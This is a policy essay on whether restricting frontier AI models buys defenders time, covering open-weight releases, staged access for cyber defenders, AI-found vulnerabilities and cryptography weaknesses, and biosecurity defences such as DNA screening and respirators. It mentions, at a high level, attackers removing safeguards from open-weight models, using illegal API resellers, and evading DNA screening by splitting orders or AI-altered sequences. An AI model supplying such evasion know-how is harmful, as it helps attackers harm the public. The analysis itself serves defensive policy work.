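China's decision matters most because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on new open-weight models.

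Chinese companies have so far continued to release open-weight models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. But only a few of them make the leading open-weight models, so the Chinese government could quickly end most of these releases. An order to stop them would probably slow the spread of dangerous capabilities more than any law Congress could pass.

### When users can switch to another country's models

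Another Just Security article argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend entirely on closed ones, so they will build on whatever open-weight models are available.

The same problem limits how long a restriction can delay a capability. A capability becomes widely available when the first developer publishes it, whichever country that developer is in. If an American company would publish a dangerous model in March and a Chinese company would publish an equivalent in June, an American ban would delay the capability by only three months, even if the ban lasted ten years.

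In early December 2026, Moonshot was probably ahead of every American developer of open-weight models, so an American ban on publishing weights would not have delayed the release of the most capable open-weight models.

The objection is weaker when no substitute exists yet. A comparable open-weight model appeared about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June. During those months, it mattered a great deal whether Anthropic and OpenAI kept their weights private and whom they allowed to use their least restricted models. Restricting American companies can help while only they have a capability, but it stops helping once a foreign competitor publishes an equivalent.

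### Short delays and lasting denial

The June order showed that a government can switch off a closed model worldwide within hours. Short delays therefore look practical while only a few developers have a capability and keep the weights private. These delays do the least harm if officials arrange them before public release and let vetted defenders keep working, as they did with GPT-5.6 but not at first with Mythos 5.

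Long-term denial of access is still largely untested. The June order lasted 18 days and ended after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, so it doesn't show that a longer restriction would have failed. Chip controls have lasted much longer, but they aim to slow a rival country's AI industry, not to keep a particular ability away from terrorists. To keep an ability from terrorists indefinitely, governments would have to stop every capable developer worldwide from publishing models that have it, and none of these restrictions attempted that.

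## The record in cybersecurity, where defenders got early access

Cybersecurity is the first field where anyone has deliberately used an adaptation buffer. After Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, defenders had roughly seven months until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The estimate is rough because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview's successor at breaking into networks, which isn't quite the same skill as finding new flaws in code.

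Anthropic and OpenAI both used staged access, which gives vetted defenders a new capability before the general public gets it. At first, the two companies disagreed about how many defenders to admit.

### Who got access

Anthropic offered the first 50 or so organisations in its programme, Project Glasswing, up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits pay for Anthropic's own product, so they probably cost the company much less than $100 million.

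In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements, because anyone who broke into a partner's systems might be able to use the model too. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

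OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is meant for a much wider group. OpenAI opposed limiting these models to "a very small number of approved partners" in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan published three weeks after Glasswing began. The company argued that criminals already get useful help from weaker models and will adopt whatever is available.

Trusted Access has several tiers, ranging from people who want to check their own code to companies that protect thousands or millions of others. Users in the higher tiers get more capable models that refuse fewer requests. In return, they must prove who they are, make legal commitments, secure their own systems, report abuse and accept monitoring. OpenAI can move a user to a lower tier or end their access.

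A wide programme reaches more defenders, but it also has more applicants to check, and one bad decision or stolen account could let an attacker in. The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of its own to security teams that apply, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. OpenAI's plan doesn't include the number of participants, so it is hard to tell which company has reached more defenders.

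### From a suspected flaw to an installed repair

A model's finding protects nobody until someone has repaired the software and users have installed the repair. For open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers, Anthropic (2026) describes a process that goes roughly like this:

1. A model reads the code and lists suspected flaws.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce each flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report.
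3. Anthropic sends the report privately to the maintainers.
4. The maintainers write a repair and release it.
5. Everyone who runs the software installs the new version.

By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner. Some maintainers ask for all the findings at once, and Anthropic then sends them findings that no person has checked.

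Finding flaws used to be the slow part of securing software, but Anthropic's public counts show that models now find them faster than people can handle them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded most of the May figures when the company first posted them.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
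| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known repairs | 97 | 629 |
| Repairs as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers repaired about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to repair the 4,458 that remained, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The real situation is probably somewhat better, because Anthropic misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce, and some of the flaws in the 3,225 reports it sent without a human check may not be real.

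The process slows down at review, reporting and repair. By November the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws. They confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had gone to maintainers, which Anthropic attributes to limited capacity. Maintainers are short of time too. Anthropic reported in May that some had asked it to send reports more slowly, and that serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair.

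Companies that repair their own code move much faster, because they don't have to persuade an overworked outsider that a flaw is real. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Other companies used Claude Security, which ran on a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

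Glasswing's partners also found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, but nobody outside the project knows how many they have repaired. At first they weren't allowed to share their findings publicly, which could have stopped one company from warning others about a flaw they had in common. Anthropic relaxed this rule in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

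### Has Glasswing delivered?

The best-known critic of Glasswing is Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. He also counted 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those catalogued in 2026.

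Anthropic's count of 629 repairs comes from the summary on the same website. Garrity notes that Anthropic updates the ledger infrequently and in large batches, so it may be out of date. More importantly, KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) objects that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the programme. When Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own products, the repair doesn't appear in the ledger. Garrity's figures therefore can't show that Glasswing as a whole has failed, though they are good evidence that open-source repairs are lagging badly.

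Garrity is also right to question Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. The figure includes flaws that someone else had already reported and others that maintainers see no need to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic and concluded that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

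Those reports came through OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October that sends maintainers unreviewed findings. Anthropic says in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it still doesn't have enough people to check everything its models find. Leaving the checking to maintainers gets reports out sooner. Anthropic recommends the service only for projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws.

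Better filtering of AI findings could help more. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. As the title suggests, maintainers would benefit even more from reports that came with a working fix.

Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (InfoQ, 2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, leaving users less time to update. Sometimes users can't update at all. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses cases in which maintainers fixed a project's main code but not the version people had installed.

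### Schools, hospitals and small utilities

Staged access leaves out most of the organisations that need protection. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. By June, about 200 had it, but Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The programme is designed around attacks that could affect 100 million people, so a small town's water company is unlikely to qualify.

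OpenAI acknowledges that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities couldn't run these models even if they had access. It plans to reach them through security vendors, firms that manage security for other organisations, and programmes supported by CISA.

*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes giving these organisations the results of the model's work without direct access to the model. A hospital's existing security software, for example, would run Mythos 5 in the background and show staff an alert or a suggested repair. The staff couldn't ask the model to write an attack, so Anthropic wouldn't have to vet them as strictly. The company also promised $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

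This is a sensible way to share the benefits without spreading the capability. But small utilities rarely write their own software, so they depend on a supplier to fix it and on someone to install the fix without interrupting the water supply. A utility with one part-time technician may gain more from a second technician than from a better model. Neither company's plan solves this staffing problem, and governments may be better placed to pay for the extra staff.

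### What governments did

Hours after Anthropic announced Glasswing's June expansion, the Trump administration signed an executive order on AI security that CyberScoop described as scaled back. The companies kept running their own access programmes. Anthropic said in August that it was working with the US government to expand access to Mythos.

The government also showed that it could interrupt these programmes when its export directive of 12 June cut off vetted defenders' access to Mythos 5 for two weeks.

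Most of the other public measures were warnings and advice. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defence within months. Such warnings can make managers take a problem seriously, but they don't provide money for repairs. In its plan, OpenAI asks for a more practical measure, a government-led hub where AI companies, cloud providers and others could share information about attacks as they happen.

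### Attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes attackers using software that lets an AI model look for weaknesses and try to exploit them with little human direction. Security professionals originally built these tools to test their clients' defences. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the model very basic instructions, and it found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

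Other countries saw similar trends. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but the total includes attacks that didn't. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

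The NCSC officials said attackers were combining their tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets a customer's software send requests to a closed model, and an illegal reseller might sell access through fraudulent or stolen accounts. Developers can do a lot about resellers by checking customers' identities, looking for accounts that many people seem to be sharing, and shutting those accounts down.

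None of this stops an attacker who has downloaded a model. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that some attackers were using older open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. They would have had those models whether or not Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. There seems to be no public count of how many attacks used open-weight models and how many used resold access, so it is hard to estimate the benefit of better account checks.

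The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were new. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that NCSC officials wrote that the tools gave attackers "no new capability" and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen. This is encouraging, because defenders already know what to do. But Glasswing concentrates on unknown flaws, so it could have done little to protect organisations that hadn't installed existing patches.

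Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's Dave Chismon warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital can't let an AI agent experiment on the system that holds its patients' records, while a criminal loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's server.

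Repairing software in a hurry is also risky. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Associated Press reported that the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its outage, and the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected. The NSA's experience shows that defenders can't simply skip tests to save time, because a faulty repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect.

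### Would it have been worse without early access?

Nobody can say how many attacks Glasswing prevented. On 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks, British officials described record numbers of software fixes. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that Linux developers alone had by then patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, but that experts hadn't yet seen a matching increase in exploitation. AI-assisted attacks may have been growing quickly from a small number, or replacing attacks that people used to do by hand.

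The repairs made through early access may have kept exploitation down, or attackers may have had so many old weaknesses to use that they never needed new ones. To find out, researchers would need to compare the partners with similar organisations that didn't benefit from early access. Such organisations are hard to find. Anthropic chose its partners because they were unusually important, so they differ from other organisations in their budgets and in how much attackers want to break in. Other organisations also benefited, since anyone can install a repaired version of an open-source program.

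Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws Anthropic was credited with finding, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws in time, so the number alone doesn't show whether the other flaws would have been useful to attackers without a repair.

Researchers could learn more by measuring how often other people independently find the same flaws. If this happens often, attackers would probably have found many of them too, and early repairs prevented real harm. Some evidence suggests that independent rediscovery is common. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670 between September and November, though some may be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice. VulnCheck also noted in June that the security company AISLE had found and fixed one flaw well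 before Anthropic reported it.

Other flaws might have stayed hidden for years. Mythos Preview found one in FFmpeg, a program for processing video, in a line of code that older testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Fixing it early may not have prevented any harm so far, but the fix would help now that criminals can download models with similar abilities. Even a complete record of 2026 would therefore miss part of what early access achieved.

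### The encryption weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so even programs that use the affected methods correctly have them.

The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, named no algorithms, and won't publish their methods, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

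The recommended defence is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a set of methods designed to resist future quantum computers. It uses different mathematics, and the companies say it doesn't have the same weaknesses. Both companies have moved their own switch up from several years away to the first half of 2027, and plan to finish their most critical systems earlier.

Defenders have one advantage here that they lacked with Glasswing, because a single family of replacements covers all of these weaknesses, while thousands of software flaws each need a separate repair. The replacements were also ready, even though few people had expected this danger, because the US standards agency NIST had published its first post-quantum standards in 2024 out of concern about quantum computers.

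Installing the new methods will still take many organisations years. They have to find every place where they use the old ones, including in equipment that is hard to update. Switching also can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. If a spy agency recorded encrypted traffic in 2025 and later learns how to break the encryption, it can read that traffic no matter how quickly the sender switches.

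Withholding the method hurts defenders less here than it would for an ordinary software flaw, because a maintainer needs the details of a bug to fix it, but a bank can replace its encryption without knowing how to break the old kind. Secrecy does make it harder for organisations to decide how much to spend and which systems to replace first. On 2 December, three US agencies reported no immediate and widespread threat in a joint statement, while the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true if the weaknesses are serious but difficult to exploit. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, also interprets the companies' statement as a sign that no collapse is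 imminent.

Without the method, outside cryptographers can't fully check these assurances or look for related weaknesses elsewhere. Other governments also have reason to worry that the NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American networks, could use the findings against anyone who hasn't yet switched.

### If someone else finds them

The buffer lasts only until someone hostile makes the same discovery, and two companies have already made it independently within a few months. Both companies acknowledge that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research. By warning the public, they have also told rivals that there is something to find. That was probably unavoidable, because they couldn't ask the world to switch without giving a reason.

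As an invented example, suppose five other groups could find the weaknesses, each with a 3% chance of doing so in any month. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97<sup>35</sup>, or about 66%, within seven months and about 97% within two years. Real groups might be much slower or faster, but even a small monthly chance adds up when organisations need years to switch.

If a researcher discovered the method and published it, the buffer would end for everyone that day. Because the method is an idea, nobody could withdraw it, and attackers might be able to use it without a frontier model or any AI at all. An intelligence agency would be more likely to keep the discovery secret. The general public would still be safe from ordinary criminals, but the agency's targets wouldn't know their buffer had ended.

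An open-weight model might also become good enough to find the weaknesses for anyone who asked. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, though nobody has measured the lag for this kind of mathematics. If the lag were similar and began in December, such a model would arrive between April and July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI might have finished switching by then, but most hospitals and water companies probably wouldn't have. Developers of open-weight models could test for this ability before publishing, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, and delay a release that would reveal the method. Designing such a test might require knowing what Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret.

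## The evidence in biosecurity, where defences are slow to build

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within a day, but protecting people from a new virus takes much longer. Scientists have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to make it, and health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time while the virus keeps spreading. If defences can't be ready in time, the case for restricting AI models is much stronger in biology than in cybersecurity.

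### Novices with known pathogens and experts with new ones

CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* distinguishes much the same two dangers as Toner. The first is language models that help novices make known pathogens. The second is biological design tools, which are AI models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences, and which could help more skilled people develop more harmful or entirely new pathogens.

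Neither danger seems to have fully arrived. In the largest laboratory trial, AI models from 2025 gave novices a modest advantage at best. Design tools couldn't yet create from scratch a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, according to a January 2026 article in War on the Rocks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND as saying in August that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

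Defenders can prepare for a known pathogen in ways they can't for a new one. They can stockpile smallpox vaccine and add the virus's genetic sequence to a list that DNA suppliers check orders against. For a pathogen that doesn't exist yet, they have to rely on general protection such as masks, clean air and the ability to develop medicines quickly.

The two threats may also merge, because if an AI agent can run a design tool well, its user may no longer need to be an expert. RAND has been studying how agents could help people with less expertise use advances in biology. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company doesn't offer this kind of ability to general users of its most capable model.

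### Does biology favour attackers?

*Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), a RAND paper by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, identifies five differences between attackers and defenders. Four of them favour attackers, according to summaries in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* and Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*.

One difficulty is speed, because a pathogen spreads exponentially while a vaccine has to be developed, tested, approved, manufactured and delivered. This is a serious problem for any country relying on a vaccine. It matters less for masks, which people can wear from the first day if they already own them.

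Attacks are also far cheaper than defences. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave an example in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. A researcher made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, while the United States spent well over $1 billion on enough smallpox vaccine for its population. The vaccine cost about 10,000 times as much as making the virus, or 1,000 times as much if getting the expertise and evading controls made the attack ten times as expensive. Defence can still be affordable at these ratios, because the United States can easily spend $1 billion on vaccine and very few terrorist groups have had $1 million to spend on a pathogen.

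Attackers can choose from more than 1,500 known human pathogens, as well as any they engineer, and defenders have to be ready for all of them. This is a good argument against relying on a separate vaccine for each disease, because an attacker can switch to a pathogen that nobody has a vaccine for. It doesn't apply to respirators, which filter out particles whichever pathogen they carry. Many of the known pathogens also spread poorly between people, so the number that could cause a pandemic is smaller.

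The last advantage for attackers is that they can fail and try again, but defenders can also recover from a failure. Each attempt gives the police another chance to catch the attacker, and a release doesn't have to become a pandemic. Snyder-Beattie described a Soviet weapons test in which smallpox reached a boat at sea, and the authorities contained the outbreak with quarantine and vaccination.

Defenders have better access to money, laboratories and knowledge than attackers, who have to work in secret. This advantage may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI gets more helpful.

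Snyder-Beattie accepts that attackers have a large cost advantage but doesn't think this makes defence impossible. He imagines ten people in ten connected boxes. The attacker infects the first person, who may be beyond help, but the defender can build a wall to protect the other nine. Germs can't get through walls or good filters, and heat, ultraviolet light and disinfectants destroy them. I find this a convincing reply to the claim that defence against biological attacks is hopeless, but walls and filters only help people who have them in place before the pathogen reaches them.

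Moulange draws a different lesson from the RAND paper. AI that designs proteins can help make a medicine or a weapon about equally well, so if attackers already have the advantage, they keep it. Moulange therefore favours technology that helps only defenders, such as forensic methods that trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it. Such tracing could deter a government that fears retaliation but would probably do little to deter a doomsday cult.

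### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy synthetic DNA, so suppliers can check the order and the buyer.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a screening policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of the genetic code, and report flagged orders. NIST, the US standards agency, will verify the screening software and test whether suppliers can be fooled. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

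The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that verified software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The biggest gap is that private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding can still buy synthetic nucleic acids from any supplier. Many suppliers may screen all their customers, but those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole US market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could also spread abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

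*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes scientists who point out other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that an attacker could split an order into short pieces and buy them from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules don't cover machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do its part.

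Screening software also has to keep up with AI. In late 2025, researchers used AI design tools to change the genetic sequences of dangerous proteins while keeping their function, and most commercial screening programs missed the altered sequences, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). Screening is therefore more likely to stop a novice who orders the sequence of a known virus than an expert who knows how to disguise it.

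The nonprofit Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. An attacker would need to find only one of the remaining suppliers, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers from learning which ones those are. But in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) acknowledge that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, because of new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop DNA synthesis machines.

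DNA screening also shows how long a defence can take to put in place even when the technology exists. The White House issued its policy 15 months after the deadline in the president's executive order, and the policy won't be in full force until October 2027, about 26 months after that deadline. This delay is several times longer than the time by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking.

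### Materials, equipment and laboratory services

An attacker also needs other materials, equipment and somewhere to work. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on these, beginning with contract laboratories, automated laboratories, live pathogens and plasmids (small loops of DNA that scientists use to carry genes). Laboratory services matter because they might let an attacker pay for skills they don't have.

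A laboratory that sells its services can check its customers, much as a DNA supplier does. Ordinary equipment is harder to control because many people need it for harmless work, and one purchase rarely reveals anything. Several suspicious purchases together might, so Monrad and colleagues want to develop ways to combine warning signs and pass them to the police.

Better enforcement of existing controls could probably start fairly quickly. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends it. But there is little evidence on how well broader controls would work. Monrad and colleagues write that no one yet knows how to design effective safeguards for the biological supply chain that still let legitimate scientists get what they need.

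### Detecting an outbreak

Snyder-Beattie's plan for a pathogen release has four parts: protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. The first three are mainly meant to keep people alive and society running until the vaccines and drugs are ready. Snyder-Beattie thought a crash programme could put the plan in place in about two and a half years, and his team believed the plan could reduce the risk of the worst biological catastrophes by at least half.

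The first step in responding to an outbreak is detecting it. Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients have symptoms that ordinary tests can't explain. This can happen quickly, as when scientists sequenced the virus that causes COVID-19 within two weeks of the first cluster of cases in Wuhan. But doctors in Seattle assumed some early patients had flu and sent them home. An airborne disease that, like HIV, took years to make people seriously ill could infect much of the world before anyone noticed.

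Scientists can also look for new pathogens in people who seem healthy, by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater or nasal swabs. In 2025 the Nucleic Acid Observatory was testing wastewater from more than 20 areas of the United States. The project found that one city in Missouri had about as much influenza A as influenza C, a type of flu that doctors rarely test for.

Snyder-Beattie expected the project to be able to detect a new virus by the time it had infected 1% of a population, which he called "not very good". In a city of a million people, that would be 10,000 infections. Detecting it at 0.1% would require about ten times as much sequencing and, if infections doubled every three days, would give defenders only about ten more days. He therefore doesn't expect sequencing to contain a fast outbreak and sees it mainly as protection against slow, silent ones.

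In June 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* described the US biosecurity system as "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain threats. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that by August, growing fears about AI had led the administration to start reviving biosecurity work after earlier cuts.

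### Masks

The cheapest part of Snyder-Beattie's plan is a stockpile of elastomeric respirators, reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters. The model he showed in the interview filters out about 99% of particles, which reduces exposure by a factor of 100. It also filters the wearer's breath, so when two people both wear one, exposure falls by a factor of 10,000. A set of filters lasts about six months, and current tests suggest the mask can last 20 years in storage.

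Wiblin had paid about $50 for each of his masks, but Snyder-Beattie was reasonably confident that large orders could cut the price to $10. At that price, 30 million masks for essential workers would cost $300 million. Masks for all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would cost $3.4 billion, or $170 million a year over 20 years. The country spends about $10 billion a year on missile defence.

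The main uncertainty is how people would use the masks. A mask that cuts the number of particles someone breathes in 100-fold cuts it only about ninefold if they take it off for a tenth of their time in contaminated air. The masks also make it harder to talk, collect condensation and don't seal well over a beard. Snyder-Beattie hadn't yet worn one for a full working week and wanted more tests of how well they fit after eight or ten hours.

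Wiblin pointed out that masks hadn't stopped COVID-19. Snyder-Beattie replied that there hadn't been enough good ones, and that people would be much more careful with a deadlier disease. Both reasons are plausible, but the second is untested for a whole population. At the time of the interview, the only large government order for masks he knew of was from the US Department of Defense.

### Clean air

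People must take off their masks to eat and sleep, so they also need safe buildings. Filters are the simplest option. Snyder-Beattie estimates that about 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a HEPA filter, which catches very fine particles. Laboratories already use filtered rooms to keep mice without immune systems alive, and these mice cost only about ten times as much as ordinary ones.

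Another option is to fill rooms with a low concentration of glycol vapour, which is used in theatrical fog machines and damages germs by drying them out. In studies of military barracks in the 1940s, it reduced germs in the air by a factor of up to 10,000. Snyder-Beattie expects a reduction by a factor of about 30 in real buildings, because air moves in and out of them. The United States already produces large amounts of suitable glycol for processing natural gas. He considers the vapour extremely safe, but thinks breathing it for long periods needs more research.

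Ultraviolet lamps can also disinfect air, but he doubted that anyone could install them everywhere within two years.

Masks would provide most of the protection against a disease that spreads only between people. If the pathogen survives outdoors, protected buildings become essential. The most extreme example is mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet and would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they could infect animals and crops as well as people. Improvised filters might keep people alive indoors for a while, but they wouldn't protect crops.

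Most of these ideas have worked only "on paper", as Snyder-Beattie put it. He wanted a team to spend two years testing them and writing a guide that people could follow in an emergency. This would cost far less than fitting new equipment in every home, but nobody was working on it full-time when he gave the interview.

### Vaccines and drugs

The first COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year. Governments and health organisations now hope to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, but even that may be too slow. Snyder-Beattie noted that the omicron variant infected about 80% of people in China within six weeks. A vaccine on day 100 would have come about eight weeks after that.

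Vaccines based on mRNA, genetic instructions that teach the body to recognise a pathogen, are the best hope for a fast defence. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a factory can switch to a new vaccine by changing only the RNA sequence. This could discourage an attacker who was counting on months without a vaccine. The article also says that detecting an attack and delivering the vaccine are harder problems.

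Some pathogens may not suit this approach. Scientists have tried for 40 years to make an HIV vaccine without success, partly because the virus attacks the cells that a vaccine relies on. Bacteria are generally harder to vaccinate against than viruses. An attacker could also design a pathogen to resist existing medicines, as Soviet scientists did when they created a strain of plague that resisted 16 antibiotics.

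Snyder-Beattie thinks medicine may favour defenders in the long run, because anything that copies itself depends on delicate molecular machinery that a drug can jam. Defenders could also choose the drug after seeing the pathogen. AI might one day design many such drugs at once and predict which are safe, but he calls this speculative and doesn't think it could be ready in two and a half years. According to *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, Dario Amodei has similarly written that attackers have an advantage in biology but that future technology could conceivably change this.

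### What could go wrong with the plan

Wiblin worried that the plan needs several difficult things to work in sequence during a disaster. Snyder-Beattie replied that many threats wouldn't require all four parts. Good masks might be enough to slow an ordinary respiratory disease until a vaccine was ready.

He was more concerned about human error and simultaneous attacks. A government might use biological weapons after a nuclear strike, or an AI system might combine them with cyberattacks. Power cuts would stop the fans that keep buildings safe. Even a rich country with enough masks could find that its foreign suppliers had stopped working. Some COVID-19 vaccines, for example, needed more than 200 components from many countries.

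People also disagree about what counts as success. Snyder-Beattie's main aim is to prevent human extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and the plan could achieve that even if millions of people died before the masks arrived. Someone who wants to prevent any attack that kills millions would consider this a terrible failure and want more prevention. Snyder-Beattie agrees that prevention should come first. He calls it "Plan A", and his programme spent most of its budget on it.

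These defences would be worth having even if AI never helped a terrorist. Snyder-Beattie cites a Center for Global Development estimate of about a 50% chance of another pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years. Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, because they help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

### Design tools that anyone can download

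Most proposals to restrict AI focus on large general-purpose models, but many biological design tools are already public. Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of the 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards. They also report that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source.

Restrictions on large language models don't affect these tools. Chip controls would miss many of them too, because some need far less computing than a frontier language model. Adding safeguards to future versions would help, but people could keep using the old ones. Even filtering dangerous data out of training isn't a lasting solution for an open tool, since Maiwald and colleagues reversed its effect for about $80.

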